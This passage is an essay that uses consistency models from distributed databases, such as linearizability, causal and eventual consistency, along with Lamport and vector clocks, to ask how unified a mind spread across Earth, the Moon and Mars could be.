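# Consistency models as a vocabulary for degrees of unity in a mind

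## Why a spread-out mind can be described in the terms of data storage

A consistency model is a rule for computer systems that keep copies of the same data in several places, where people or programs can read and change it. The rule determines which answers a reader may get. Some rules are strict enough that nobody can tell there is more than one copy. Others allow the copies to differ for hours and require only that they eventually agree.

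A mind could resemble a storage system that keeps copies of its data in several places. Writers on the far future have long imagined minds that run on machines as large as planets, or on machines scattered across the Solar System. Such a mind would keep copies of its beliefs, memories and intentions so far apart that a change to one would take seconds or minutes to reach the others, and until then the copies would differ. The idea under test is that whether this is still one mind is a matter of degree, and that engineers have already named the degrees by ranking storage systems according to how closely their copies must agree.

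### Copies, reads and writes

Suppose an airline keeps one copy of its seat map in London and another in Tokyo. Each copy is a replica. *The Many Faces of Consistency* (Aguilera and Terry, 2016) uses that word for any copy of the data that a system maintains, including the temporary copies a processor keeps nearby for speed. A clerk in London who gives seat 14C to a passenger performs a write, and a clerk in Tokyo who looks up 14C performs a read. Each operation starts when somebody submits it and finishes when the response comes back, so operations at different places can overlap.

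A history is the record of these operations, with their start and finish times and the values they returned. Say London's write finishes at noon, and Tokyo's read, which starts one second later, returns "empty". Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system guarantees. Jepsen's *Consistency Models*, a reference guide from a group that tests databases for broken guarantees, defines a consistency model as the set of histories that count as legal. A store that offers a given model guarantees that nothing outside the set will happen, and its users have to be ready for anything inside it. A stronger model is a smaller set. *Database consistency models* (Shapiro and Sutra, 2018) reaches the same ranking by starting from an ideal store, one that seems to do one thing at a time and whose reads always return the last value written. It calls every departure from that ideal an anomaly, and the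 more anomalies a store allows, the weaker its model.

How strong the consistency model should be depends on the data. Aguilera and Terry note that a change to an internet domain name may not be visible in some places for hours, and is only guaranteed to reach them eventually. Airline seat assignments must take effect immediately and exclude each other, or two passengers could be given the same seat.

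Message delay is the time a message takes to get from one replica to another. It means that Tokyo's information from London is out of date. A partition is a period in which messages between some replicas do not arrive. If a partition separates Tokyo from London, Tokyo gets no information from London.

### Three meanings of "consistency"

The word "consistency" causes trouble, because at least three different things go by it.

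Logicians call a set of statements consistent if it contains no contradiction. Database engineers often mean that the stored data obey the database's rules, which Decker, Muñoz-Escoí and Misra (2015), in *Data Consistency*, call semantic consistency. In their example, someone enters the fact that Fred married Fred into a database with a rule that nobody can marry themselves. Such rules usually go well beyond logic. For example, a rule might forbid assigning two passengers to one seat, though doing so involves no logical contradiction. People who build distributed systems use a third sense, agreement between replicas, when they speak of consistency models. Shapiro and Sutra warn at the start of their article that the database and distributed-systems communities use the word differently.

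One of the three can easily fail while another holds. If London and Tokyo both record that 14C belongs to Ito and also to Okafor, the replicas agree but break the airline's rule. Alternatively, London's copy may give the seat to Ito while Tokyo's gives it to Okafor. Each copy alone is then free of contradiction and obeys the rule, but the copies disagree, and between them the airline has given the seat away twice. A rule like this one, which must hold across all sites together, is an invariant. Truth is a separate matter. If a database holds the wrong birth date for someone and nothing else in it contradicts that date, Decker and colleagues do not count the mistake as an inconsistency.

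A distinction from Aguilera and Terry further complicates the third sense. State consistency constrains what the replicas hold, operation consistency constrains what reads return, and a system can do badly on the first while doing well on the second. The Morning Paper's *The many faces of consistency*, a blog summary of their article, gives the example of three servers. A write goes to any two of them, and the third lags behind. A reader queries any two and, if they differ, takes the value with the later timestamp. Any two pairs of servers overlap, so the reader always reaches at least one server with the newest value and gets a current answer even when the servers don't match. If a mind worked like this, an observer who looked inside would find parts that disagree, even though the mind's answers to questions expressed a single opinion.

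### Beliefs, memories and intentions as stored items

In the mapping from storage to mind, a site is one location of the mind, with its own processing and its own replicas of some of the mind's contents. A site performs a read when it consults a belief and a write when it changes one. A memory is stored state. An intention is a record derived from earlier reads, because the mind formed it on the basis of certain beliefs as it found them at the time.

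The treatment of intentions probably matters most. A plan can be stale from the moment the mind forms it, meaning that an update elsewhere has already replaced the readings it rests on. Correcting the underlying belief does not by itself correct the plan. In Shapiro and Sutra's account of databases, one transaction (a bundle of operations that the system treats as a unit) depends on another if it reads a version of the data that the other wrote, either directly or through a chain of such reads. Treating a plan as the first transaction and a change of belief as the second makes it possible to trace which plans rest on which evidence.

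People who build teams of AI agents already describe the agents' memory largely in terms of data storage. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, treat the memory of agents built on large language models as a problem in computer design, with caches and a need for consistency models. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise treats conflicting facts and stale memories as problems of distributed systems and databases. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally defined consistency for such memories. By June, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cited a first formal hierarchy, machine-checked, by Khan.

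All of this concerns several agents that share a store, and applying the terms to the parts of a single mind is a further step. Yu and colleagues also point out that an agent's memory holds evidence and plans, that the dependencies between entries are mostly undeclared, and that conflicts between entries are often conflicts of meaning. These observations are a reason for caution in taking that step.

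Still, the mapping gives the thesis an exact form. Everything that the sites of a mind read and write makes up a history. For a given kind of item, the mind's degree of unity is the strongest consistency model that all its histories satisfy. One mind is more unified than another if the strongest model it satisfies is stronger than the other's.

The word "degree" is imprecise here. Jepsen points out that some models are incomparable, since each allows behaviour that the other forbids, so two minds could be unified in different ways without either being more unified. A single mind could also be at different levels for different items. Aguilera and Terry give the example of a website that might wait for every replica to store a user's new password but not wait for less important changes. The thesis would fail if two minds at the same level plainly differed in how unified they were, or if the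 level made no difference to whether a mind can act coherently.

### Signal delay against thinking speed

The question would hardly arise if signals crossed a mind instantly. Anders Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measures the delay with the ratio L/t, where L is the time a signal takes to cross the system and t is the time one step of local processing takes. According to his paper *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, signals in the human brain take from a few milliseconds to about 100 milliseconds, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so L/t is between 0.1 and 10. Across a microchip it is about 0.3.

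Sandberg then calculates how large a system can be while keeping the ratio near one. A signal at the speed of light c crosses a sphere of radius R in at most 2R/c. To keep this time within t, R can be at most tc/2. A signal takes 0.04 seconds to cross a planet-sized system with a radius of 6,000 km, so the system can stay synchronized at about 25 cycles a second. If each step must also wait for a reply, the signal crosses twice, so either the maximum radius halves to tc/4 or the same planet runs at half the rate.

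For a mind with steps of 10 milliseconds, roughly the brain's pace, the one-way formula allows a radius of 1,500 km. In the mailing-list message *Fermi Paradox and Transcension*, Sandberg (2012) gave a radius of 300 km for a human-type mind, which would limit the crossing time to 2 milliseconds. He did not derive the figure in the message, but the difference suggests that any such limit depends on how closely one wants the parts coordinated.

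Sandberg suggests that larger systems could be built as a hierarchy of subsystems, each small enough to stay synchronized internally, which communicate with one another on slower timescales and so form "a unified larger system". He treats unity as a matter of degree, though it is not clear what he means by "unified". If such a machine is slowed to 3 percent of its speed, it produces less waste heat and can grow a thousand times wider, but the synchronized subsystems can grow only about 32 times wider. Their number therefore rises some 30,000-fold, and the whole, in his words, "becomes less unified". The number of subsystems doesn't show how closely they agree, which a consistency model would specify.

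Others on the Extropy mailing list, where enthusiasts had discussed planet-sized computers since the early 1990s, doubted that very large minds could be unified at all. In *Upload/Download*, which reposts an article of his from 2012, Henson (2024) wrote that a mind cannot "be of one mind" if light delay keeps much of it unaware of the current situation. He was mainly concerned with minds that run a million times faster than ours, for which he estimated that light's round trip to the Moon would feel like two months (the correct figure is about one). He expected communities of such minds to shrink to a few hundred metres across.

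In *Re: goo prophylaxis*, Clemmensen (1997) quotes and answers Paul Hughes, who pointed out that two centres of one mind would both keep changing while signals travelled between them. With a long enough delay, the second might have developed a will and an outlook too different from the first's to count as the same being. Hughes thought a single identity would be very complicated at the size of a planet, very unlikely at the size of the Solar System and impossible across stars. Clemmensen replied that a nerve pulse takes about as long to cross a brain as light takes to cross a star. That is wrong for a star like the Sun, which light takes between four and five seconds to cross, over forty times the slowest brain delay in Sandberg's figures. Clemmensen's better point is that a human consciousness may itself arise from many interacting parts, and we still call the result one intelligence.

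Hughes has the stronger version of the worry. Taken strictly, Henson's condition would disqualify the human brain, where changes in one part also reach the others late. Hughes instead considers how much the parts change during a delay, so one of twenty minutes could be harmless for a belief that changes once a year and fatal for one that changes every second.

### One mind on Earth, the Moon and Mars

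A mind with sites on Earth, the Moon and Mars is a convenient test case because the delays are well known. A radio signal from the Moon takes an average of 1.27 seconds to reach Earth, according to ESA's *Ten things you didn't know about the Moon* (2021). Central Florida Public Media's *Here is the first livestream from Mars* (2023) gives a range of 3 to 22 minutes for light from Mars, depending on the planets' positions, while ESA's *Adventures in time and space* gives 4 to 25. Mars is about the same distance from the Moon as from Earth. If each site works in steps of 10 milliseconds, Sandberg's ratio has the following values.

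| Link | One way | Earliest reply | Delay in local steps (L/t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth–Moon | 1.27 s | 2.54 s | 127 |
| Earth–Mars, closest | 3 min | 6 min | 18,000 |
| Earth–Mars, farthest | 22 min | 44 min | 132,000 |

The brain's figure is at most 10. Faster processors at the three sites would only make the ratio worse.

Communication with Mars is also subject to real partitions. About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts the radio link. In the NASA study *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd put the average disruption at about 12 days if the link fails whenever Mars appears within two degrees of the Sun, and about 20 days if it fails within three degrees. Earth and the Moon can still communicate during that time. A relay spacecraft far ahead of or behind Earth on its orbit could carry signals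 around the Sun, replacing the partition with a longer delay of about five extra minutes each way.

The three sites share beliefs about the world, memories of what each has seen and done, and intentions, including promises to outsiders. Suppose the mind owns one cargo ship, docked at the Moon. Every site holds a replica of the belief that the ship is fit to fly, the ship's inspection log, and the list of promises to lend it out. The invariant is that the mind never promises the ship to two parties for the same dates.

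Now suppose Mars is 20 light-minutes away, with all times on Earth's clock. At noon the Moon site finds a crack in the hull and writes "unfit". The news reaches Earth 1.27 seconds later. At 12:10 a settlement on Mars asks for the ship, and the Mars site reads its own replica, finds "fit" and promises the ship for the spring. The news reaches Mars at 12:20. When the Mars site makes the promise, its beliefs contain no contradiction and, as far as it can tell, it is keeping every rule. But the promise is already stale, because it rests on a belief that the Moon site replaced ten minutes earlier.

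Suppose also that at 11:55, before anybody knew of the crack, Earth had promised the ship to someone else for the same spring. The Mars promise then breaks the invariant at 12:10, and no site can detect the conflict until Earth's message reaches Mars at 12:15. This whole history is possible for a mind whose replicas only have to agree eventually, but not for one that has to behave like a single copy.

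## The order of events in a mind without a shared clock

Every time in the ship example came from Earth's clock, but the Mars site acted only on the messages that had reached it by 12:10. Describing such a mind requires an order of events that depends on messages. Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defined the one that computer scientists still use.

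### Happened-before

Lamport treats a system as a collection of processes, each of which is a sequence of events. In a spread-out mind the processes are the sites, and an event can be a new belief, a promise, or the sending or receipt of a message. One event a happened before another event b, written a → b, in exactly these cases:

1. Both occur at the same site, and a comes first there.
2. a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of the same message.
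3. Some event c lies between them, with a → c and c → b.

Two different events are concurrent if neither happened before the other.

Lamport explains a → b as meaning that a could have causally affected b, whether or not it did. If the Mars site receives a report about the ship and then adjusts the heating in a greenhouse, the report's arrival happened before the adjustment, even if it had no effect on it. Happened-before therefore includes some pairs of events with no influence between them, but it includes every pair where influence travelled through the mind's own messages.

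The promise of the ship that Earth made at 11:55 happened before the Moon site found the crack at noon, because Earth's message about the promise reached the Moon in between. The promise that the Mars site made at 12:10 is concurrent with both events. "Concurrent" therefore can't mean "at the same time", since one of those two events came before the other. The order is partial, which means that only some pairs of events are ranked.

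### Clocks that count events

A Lamport clock is a counter at each site. The site raises its counter between any two successive events, and every message carries the sender's count. Before a site records the receipt of a message, it raises its counter above the message's count if it isn't already higher. These rules guarantee that if a → b, then a has a lower count than b.

The reverse does not hold, because one event can have a higher count than another without resulting from it. Suppose that, in a single event, Earth learns a solar storm is coming and tells the Moon. Mars, which has heard nothing, forms a belief about its own weather. Earth's event gets the count 1, the Moon's receipt of the news gets 2, and the belief on Mars gets 1. The Moon's count is higher than Earth's because Earth's news led to the Moon's event. It is also higher than the count on Mars, though the belief there did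 not lead to the Moon's event, and nobody could distinguish the two cases from the counts alone.

Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern independently solved this problem in the late 1980s with vector clocks. Each site keeps a list of counters, one for every site, which all start at zero. A site adds 1 to its own entry at each of its events, and every message carries the sender's whole list. On receiving a message, the site goes through the list and takes the larger of its own number and the message's number for each entry, then adds 1 to its own entry. One vector is lower than another if none of its entries is higher and at least one is lower. If V(a) is the vector of event a, then

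a → b if and only if V(a) < V(b).

With the entries in the order Earth, Moon, Mars, Earth's news has the vector (1,0,0), the Moon's receipt of it (1,1,0) and the belief on Mars (0,0,1). Earth's vector is lower than the Moon's, which correctly places the news before its receipt. But (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) cannot be compared, because each is higher than the other in at least one entry, so the events are concurrent. Every message must carry one counter per site, which is negligible for three sites but a great deal of data for a mind with millions of them.

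Here are both kinds of clock for the ship example, with times to the nearest minute.

| Event | Earth's clock | Lamport clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth promises the ship | 11:55 | 1 | (1,0,0) |
| Moon hears of Earth's promise | 11:55 | 2 | (1,1,0) |
| Moon finds the crack | 12:00 | 3 | (1,2,0) |
| Earth hears of the crack | 12:00 | 4 | (2,2,0) |
| Mars promises the ship | 12:10 | 1 | (0,0,1) |
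| Mars hears of Earth's promise | 12:15 | 2 | (1,0,2) |
| Mars hears of the crack | 12:20 | 4 | (1,2,3) |

The vector of the Mars site's promise has a zero in the Moon's entry, which shows that no news from the Moon had reached Mars when it promised the ship. The promise looks reckless by Earth's clock alone, because it came ten minutes after the mind had found the ship unfit. If the Mars site had waited until 12:25, the promise would have been the third event there, after the two messages. Its vector would have been (1,2,3), which is higher than the crack's (1,2,0), and the mind could no longer have blamed the delay. Vector clocks can't settle much more than this, since they record what reached a site and not which beliefs the site used.

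Sometimes a mind still needs a single order for all its events, such as when it must decide which of two promises to keep. Lamport sorts events by their counts and breaks ties with a fixed ranking of the sites. Both promises have the count 1, so if Earth ranks above Mars, every site will eventually conclude that Earth's promise came first. If Mars ranked above Earth, they would all conclude that Mars's promise did. Lamport calls the result "somewhat arbitrary".

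The order a system gives events can also conflict with what outsiders know. In Lamport's example, someone makes a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a different computer. The system may well put the friend's request first, because the phone call was not one of its messages. The same conflict could arise when a mind's customers talk to each other.

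### Delay, clocks and motion

At 12:10 the Mars site could not know what the Moon site was doing at 12:10, because of the signal delay. The delay does not mean that the two sites cannot share a clock, or that relativity leaves no fact about what the Moon site was doing at that time.

A process cannot know what another process has done until a message arrives, whatever the distance between them. Lamport notes that before then it can at most know what the other process was planning to do. Sites that have agreed on a schedule can rely on it, barring accidents.

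Trencséni (2026), in *PaxosLease in Relativistic Inertial Frames*, describes how an observer can date a distant event by noting when its light arrives and subtracting the travel time. Two observers at rest relative to each other will get the same date, so they can share a clock. To set a clock on Mars, Earth could send a signal at noon, receive the reply at 12:40 and assume that the signal reached Mars halfway between, at 12:20. The Mars site can then work out that the Moon site found the crack at noon, ten minutes before the promise, but only once the news arrives at 12:20.

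The clocks don't even have to be very good. Lamport showed that they will never date an effect before its cause if

ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ,

where ε is the largest difference between two clocks, κ is the largest error in the rate at which a clock runs, and μ is the shortest time in which one site can influence another. Between Earth and the Moon μ is a little over a second, and between Earth and Mars it is at least three minutes. Greater distance thus makes the requirement easier to meet. Lamport puts κ at about one in a million for ordinary crystal clocks, so during a 20-day blackout behind the Sun, two of them would drift apart by at most 3.5 seconds. Light takes more than 20 minutes to reach Mars at that time.

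Borrill (2026), in *Why Synchronized Time is a Fiction*, disputes that this amounts to a shared time. He argues that nobody can measure the speed of light in one direction without first synchronizing two clocks, so placing the signal's arrival at the halfway point is a convention. Any time between noon and 12:40 would fit the observations equally well. He concludes that people have mistaken global time, a convention, for a measurement. He may be right, but the sites need only a convention. No signal could connect the arrival on Mars with anything that happens on Earth between noon and 12:40, so none of the permitted choices puts an effect before its cause.

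Relative motion does more than make clocks hard to set. Suppose that one observer finds two events to be Δt apart in time and Δx apart in space. For a second observer, who moves at speed v along the line between them, the time difference is

Δt′ = γ(Δt − vΔx/c²), with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

If light could not have travelled from one event to the other, the time difference between them changes sign for some relative speeds below c. The second observer then finds that the events happened in the opposite order, and both observers are correct.

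The Moon site's discovery and the Mars site's promise are 10 minutes apart in time and 20 light-minutes apart in space. An observer flying from the Moon towards Mars at more than half the speed of light would therefore find that the promise came first. But Earth moves around the Sun at only about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, observers would disagree about the timing of events 20 light-minutes apart by 0.12 seconds, or 12 of the mind's 10-millisecond steps. A signal between the sites takes 120,000 steps, so delay is a much more serious problem than the relativity of simultaneity for a mind on planets.

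A mind with sites on very fast spacecraft would have to state its invariants more carefully. Trencséni's example is a lease, an exclusive right to use something for a fixed term. The usual rule, that at most one party may hold the lease at any time, is ambiguous for observers in relative motion because they disagree about which events are simultaneous. He instead requires that light from the end of one lease be able to reach the next holder by the time that holder's lease begins. All observers agree on whether this condition is met. To guarantee it, those who grant the lease must refuse other applicants for k times the term, where k = √((1 + β)/(1 − β)) and β is the relative speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At Earth's orbital speed, this extends the period of refusal for a one-hour lease by 0.36 seconds.

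### Messages that nobody sent

Lamport took the idea of a partial order from physics. In his later commentary on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, he writes that his "visceral understanding of special relativity" let him see at once what an earlier note on timestamps by Paul Johnson and Bob Thomas was trying to do. In relativity, one event comes before another if a signal could have passed from the first to the second. Lamport counts only the messages that processes actually send, because he wanted to judge a system by what happened in it without having to know what could have happened.

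As a result, two events can be concurrent even when light had time to travel from one to the other. Suppose the Moon site finds the crack at noon but doesn't report it until 1 p.m., and the Mars site promises the ship at 12:30. Light that left the Moon at noon reached Mars at 12:20, so all observers, whatever their speed, agree that the discovery came first. The discovery and the promise are still concurrent, because no message had travelled from the Moon to Mars between them.

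Landers and Kramer (2026), in *Light Cone Consistency*, overlook this when they write that distance forces concurrency and treat "concurrent" as equivalent to "spacelike-separated", the physicists' term for events that no signal could connect. Spacelike-separated events are always concurrent, but the promise at 12:30 shows that concurrent events are not always spacelike-separated. No report of the crack could have reached the Mars site by 12:10, but a prompt one would have prevented the promise at 12:30. The difference matters for judging a mind because two minds of the same size could differ greatly in how much of their internal disagreement they could have avoided.

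### A single copy for every observer

Under linearizability, every operation seems to take effect on a single copy of the data, at one instant between the operation's start and end. This model assumes that all starts and ends have one order in time, but they don't when sites are in relative motion. Gilbert and Golab (2014) therefore proposed relativistic linearizability, which they define by cause and effect, without a global clock.

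If two operations may come in either order unless the end of one could have influenced the start of the other, each entry in a register can be consistent while the register as a whole is not. Suppose Earth and Mars each have an entry in a register of claims to a ship. At noon Earth writes its claim, reads the Mars entry and finds it empty. At 12:10, before a signal from Earth could arrive, Mars writes its claim, reads Earth's entry and finds that empty too, so both sites think the ship is theirs. Each entry passes the test separately, because Earth's read of the Mars entry can come before the Mars write, and the Mars read of Earth's entry can come before Earth's write. Together, however, the entries require a circular order, with Earth's write before Earth's read, Earth's read before the Mars write, the Mars write before the Mars read, and the Mars read before Earth's write.

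Gilbert and Golab make sure that their definition has a property called locality, which means that a collection of items satisfies the definition exactly when each item satisfies it on its own. This avoids cases where two items pass separately but fail together.

They conjectured that several well-known linearizable algorithms would also meet the relativistic standard, but Siddhartha Jayanti, a computer scientist at Dartmouth, pointed out that they had not formally proved it. According to Dartmouth's *Coordinating Computers In a Relativistic Universe* (2025), Jayanti proved in general that if an algorithm is correct in the classical setting, every observer will agree that it is correct in the relativistic one, though they may disagree about why.

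In *Analyzing Linearizability in Relativistic Distributed Systems*, Aeini and Golab (2026) have since used Gilbert and Golab's techniques to prove two important cases. One is the replicated state machine, in which every site carries out the same commands in the same order. The other is the ABD family of algorithms (named after Attiya, Bar-Noy and Dolev), in which a site reads or writes a shared value by consulting a majority of the replicas. For these algorithms, they prove a stronger form of relativistic linearizability than Jayanti's theorem does.

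Relativity by itself does not stop a spread-out mind from behaving like a single copy. But according to Landers and Kramer, it does mean that no observer can read off a single order for all operations from the signals that have reached it. The sites have to create that order by exchanging messages, and an exchange with Mars takes between 6 and 44 minutes.

### Minsky on mental time

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that even an ordinary human mind has no present moment shared by all its parts. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he describes the mind as a society of simple agents organized into agencies, and in a section called *Momentary Mental Time* he asks what "now" could mean to one of them.

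In Minsky's example, you meet your friend Jack. An agency called Faces recognizes his face, another called Voices recognizes his voice, and both send messages to Names, which recalls his name. Faces also sends a message to Places, which remembers where you have seen Jack before, and Voices sends one to Quotes, which remembers things he has said. If asked whether you saw or heard Jack first, Places would answer that you saw him first and Quotes that you heard him first, because each goes by the message that reached it first. Minsky adds that no agent can know for certain what another is doing at the same moment. It can only send a query, and other agents may change the state of the one it asked before a truthful reply arrives. He concludes that each agent "lives in a slightly different world of time".

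Lamport's analysis supports Minsky's point about queries, which is sound, but the example of Jack shows less than Minsky intends. Places and Quotes correctly report the order in which news reached them, but it doesn't follow that there is no answer to which recognition came first. If Faces and Voices timestamped their messages from a common clock, Places and Quotes would agree on the order once they had each received both messages. If the messages carried vector clocks instead, both would report that the recognitions were concurrent. Relativity doesn't support the stronger conclusion either, since light crosses a head in about a billionth of a second.

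Minsky also claims that each agency must have a slightly different sense of the past. This is true of the recent past, but agencies can come to hold the same record of older events as messages arrive, so the differences need not extend much further back than the longest delay. That delay is about a tenth of a second in a brain, by Sandberg's figures for nerve signals. In the mind on Earth, the Moon and Mars, it would be up to 22 minutes if every site reported everything immediately. Dennett and Kinsbourne asked a separate question, whether the order a person experiences has to match any order of events in the brain.

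### Wentworth's case against timelines

In *Against Time in Agent Models*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, uses a common programming error to draw a conclusion about how to model agents. One process changes a database field from "foo" to "bar" and then writes "bar" to a cache, a copy kept for quick access. A second process reads the field and writes what it found to the cache. If the second process reads "foo" before the change but writes it to the cache after the first process has finished, the field ends up as "bar" and the cache as "foo".

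Programmers tend to miss such errors when they imagine that the whole system has one state, which a rule updates step by step. Wentworth argues that no single timeline can represent the two processes, A and B, accurately. A's first step has no fixed order relative to B's first step, so at best they happen "at the same time". The same is true of A's second step and B's first step. But A's second step comes after its first, so they can't both be simultaneous with B's first step.

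Wentworth proposes using a directed acyclic graph instead. Each node is a local computation, with arrows to the computations that use its result, and the graph has no loops. An agent is a region of this graph. Its boundary is roughly a Markov blanket, a set of nodes that separates the inside from the outside. Someone who knows the values of these nodes learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. He says this is not quite right, but a good place to start.

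One commenter objected that the graph does not fit the example. In a standard causal model, each node depends only on its parents and some independent noise, but here the timing determines which write a process reads. The commenter later withdrew part of the objection, deciding that Wentworth probably did intend a model without this dependence, but noted that Wentworth hadn't explained how to build one. The objection seems right to me for a graph that has to cover every possible run. In the ship example, an arrow leads from the crack to the promise only if the Mars site makes its promise after 12:20. A graph of a single run avoids this problem, but a graph of all runs would need to include the delays as causes.

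Another comment concerned processors with "weak memory". Two programs share the variables X and Y, both initially 0. One writes 1 to X and then reads Y, while the other writes 1 to Y and then reads X. Both can read 0, even though no interleaving of the four operations allows it. The two claims to the ship follow the same pattern, which here occurs inside a single computer. The commenter explained that a write is not really a single event. On that reading, the partial order survives as long as a modeller separates the moment when a program issues a write from the moments when others can see it. Similarly, "the mind changed its belief" describes a different event at each site. A comment in the same thread suggested studying how minds could maintain invariants under weaker levels of consistency.

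The approach also fails if there are closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that return to their own starting point. Lamport excludes such cases because, he says, an event that happens before itself does not seem physically meaningful. Borrill criticizes this kind of assumption in *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026), arguing that happened-before assumes a direction of time that physics does not require. Part of his case rests on quantum experiments in which the order of two operations is indefinite, and he admits that the link between these and the convention about light is "suggestive but not yet rigorous". There is no reason to expect loops in time between sites that exchange ordinary radio messages.

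Lamport's own work is harder to reconcile with Wentworth's argument. In 1978, Lamport made the same observation about simultaneity to explain why a lower count does not always mean an earlier event, but he still put all the events on one timeline. His commentary describes a distributed system as a sequential state machine implemented by a network of processors. Wentworth's proof shows that "unordered" cannot mean "simultaneous". It does not rule out a model with step-by-step updates, but it does show that such a model's timeline will contain some orderings that nothing in the system accounts for.

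Whether such a model suits a mind depends on whether its sites wait to hear from one another before acting. In Lamport's state machine, a site carries out a command only after it has learned of every command with an earlier or equal timestamp from all the other sites. A mind that worked like this would go through one sequence of states, even if the site on Mars reached each state later than the site on Earth. If the sites act without waiting, one can still use Earth's clock to write down the state of the whole mind at 12:10, but no site could have acted on that state.

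## Four levels of agreement, from a single copy to agreement in the end

Engineers define the best-known consistency models with versions of one test. Applied to a mind, the test is whether a single copy of the mind's contents, handling one operation at a time, could have given the same answers that the mind's sites got. Linearizability also requires the copy to handle operations in an order consistent with real time, so an operation that finished before another began must come first. Sequential consistency removes that real-time requirement. Causal consistency allows a different hypothetical copy for each site, and eventual consistency requires only that the replicas agree in the end.

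### Linearizability

Herlihy and Wing (1990), in *Linearizability*, start from the fact that operations take time. One operation precedes another if it ends before the other starts, and overlapping operations have no order. A sequential history has no overlapping operations, and it is legal if every item behaves as specified. For a stored belief, this means that each read returns the most recently written value.

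Some operations may still be in progress when the record stops. Give some of these an end, drop the rest, and call the result H′. The original history is linearizable if this can produce an H′ for which there is a legal sequential history S such that:

1. each site performs the same operations in the same order, with the same results, in H′ and in S;
2. any operation that precedes another in H′ also precedes it in S.

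MIT's *Lecture 4* (2025), course notes on distributed systems, has a simpler version. It must be possible to pick an instant within each operation so that a single server, executing each operation at its chosen instant, would have returned the same results.

The second condition as printed in 1990 referred to the original history instead of H′. Sela, Herlihy and Petrank (2021), in *Linearizability: A Typo*, showed that the missing prime matters for unfinished operations. Suppose the Mars site reads at 11:50 that the ship is unfit. At noon the Moon site starts the first write of "unfit", and the record stops before it finishes. The printed definition allowed this, because it let the unfinished write go anywhere in S, even before the read. A site could then hold a belief that no part of the mind had yet formed. Sela and colleagues regard the error as a slip that invalidated no later paper,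 but it would matter for a mind with forty-minute round trips, which would nearly always have an unfinished operation.

A linearizable mind would seem to each of its sites to be in one place, apart from the time it takes to look things up. Once any read has returned a new value, no read that starts later may return the old one, even if the write is still in progress and the second reader has no record of the write. So an outsider who questioned two sites in turn would never get an older answer after a newer one. Two sites could give different answers only if the questions overlapped with a change or with each other.

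### Sequential consistency

Lamport defined sequential consistency in *How to Make a Multiprocessor Computer That Correctly Executes Multiprocess Programs* (1979). He had noticed that programs for several processors were written as if all the processors used the same word in memory, when each used the copy in its own cache. He required that all operations fit one order, in which each processor's operations keep their own sequence and each read returns the latest value written. This is Herlihy and Wing's condition 1 without condition 2.

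The stale belief about the ship separates the two models. Mars is again 20 light-minutes away, and the ship's condition starts as "fit".

- Moon: writes *condition* = unfit at 12:00
- Earth: reads *condition* → unfit at 12:01
- Mars: reads *condition* → fit at 12:10

Sequential consistency allows this history, since a single copy could have handled the Mars read first, then the Moon's write, then Earth's read. Linearizability forbids it, because the Moon's write finished before the Mars read began. Linearizability would still forbid it if the write had stayed open until Mars confirmed it, since Earth had already read "unfit" by 12:01.

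*Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (Viotti and Vukolić, 2015), a survey of more than 50 models, describes sequential consistency as a guarantee about order, not recency. Sequential consistency sets no limit on how far behind a site may be.

The sites themselves could not detect the difference, because for every sequentially consistent history there is a linearizable one, namely S, in which each site does and reads the same things. The Mars site would have to compare clocks with the Moon, or hear from somebody outside the mind, to learn that its belief was old when it consulted it. Two outsiders could find out easily by comparing notes and watches, since one would have heard "unfit" on Earth at 12:01 and the other "fit" on Mars at 12:10. But Mars would only be at an earlier point in the same sequence of changes, and however many sites the outsiders questioned, they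 would never find two that disagreed about the order in which the mind's beliefs had changed.

### Causal consistency

In an example from Jepsen's *Causal Consistency*, Attiya asks two friends in a chat whether they should have lunch. Barbarella answers yes and Cyrus answers no. Participants may see the answers in different orders, but nobody may see an answer before the question.

Ahamad and colleagues gave an exact definition under the name "causal memory" in 1995, in the paper usually cited for it, according to *when is causal broadcast not enough for causal memory* (2024). Causal precedence is Lamport's happened-before, with writes and the reads that return their values in place of sent and received messages. Each site must have a serialization of its own operations and all other sites' writes that respects causal precedence. A serialization, as Kaempfer uses the term in *Causal Memory*,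 is an order in which every read returns the most recent value written. The order may differ between sites.

The double claim to the ship, with reads by the Moon site added, shows what this permits. Both claims start as "no".

- Earth: writes *Earth's claim* = yes, then reads *Mars's claim* → no
- Mars: writes *Mars's claim* = yes, then reads *Earth's claim* → no
- Moon: later reads *Earth's claim* → yes and *Mars's claim* → yes

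No single order explains this history. One of the two writes would have to come first, and the site that made the second write checked after making it, so it should have found a "yes". Sequential consistency therefore forbids this history. Programs rely on this guarantee when each raises a flag, checks the other's flag and goes ahead only if it is down. Causal consistency allows the history because neither claim led to the other, so the sites can order them differently. In Earth's order, the Mars claim comes after Earth's check, and in Mars's order, the Earth claim comes after Mars's check.

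Each site of a causally consistent mind would have a coherent account of its own experience. It would remember what it had done, and it would never receive news without the earlier news that led to it. But an outsider who asked both Earth and Mars which claim came first could get two different answers, each correct by that site's own records, and checking within either site would reveal no mistake.

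### Eventual consistency

Under eventual consistency, if nobody makes further changes to an item, all reads of it will eventually return the same value. Viotti and Vukolić credit Terry and colleagues with first defining it in 1994.

That condition would make the promise almost useless for a mind that never stops thinking. Viotti and Vukolić also give a formal version, due to Sebastian Burckhardt, which doesn't depend on a pause. After any write has ended, each site may start only finitely many operations that fail to take the write into account. What a site reads must also follow from the writes it has taken into account, and nothing may be its own cause. Still, no finite record could show that a mind had broken the promise about delivery, because however long the Mars site has believed that the ship is fit, it may yet change that belief.

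The next history separates eventual from causal consistency. The inspection log starts as "sound" and the trip as "planned".

- Moon: writes *log* = crack
- Earth: reads *log* → crack, then writes *trip* = cancelled
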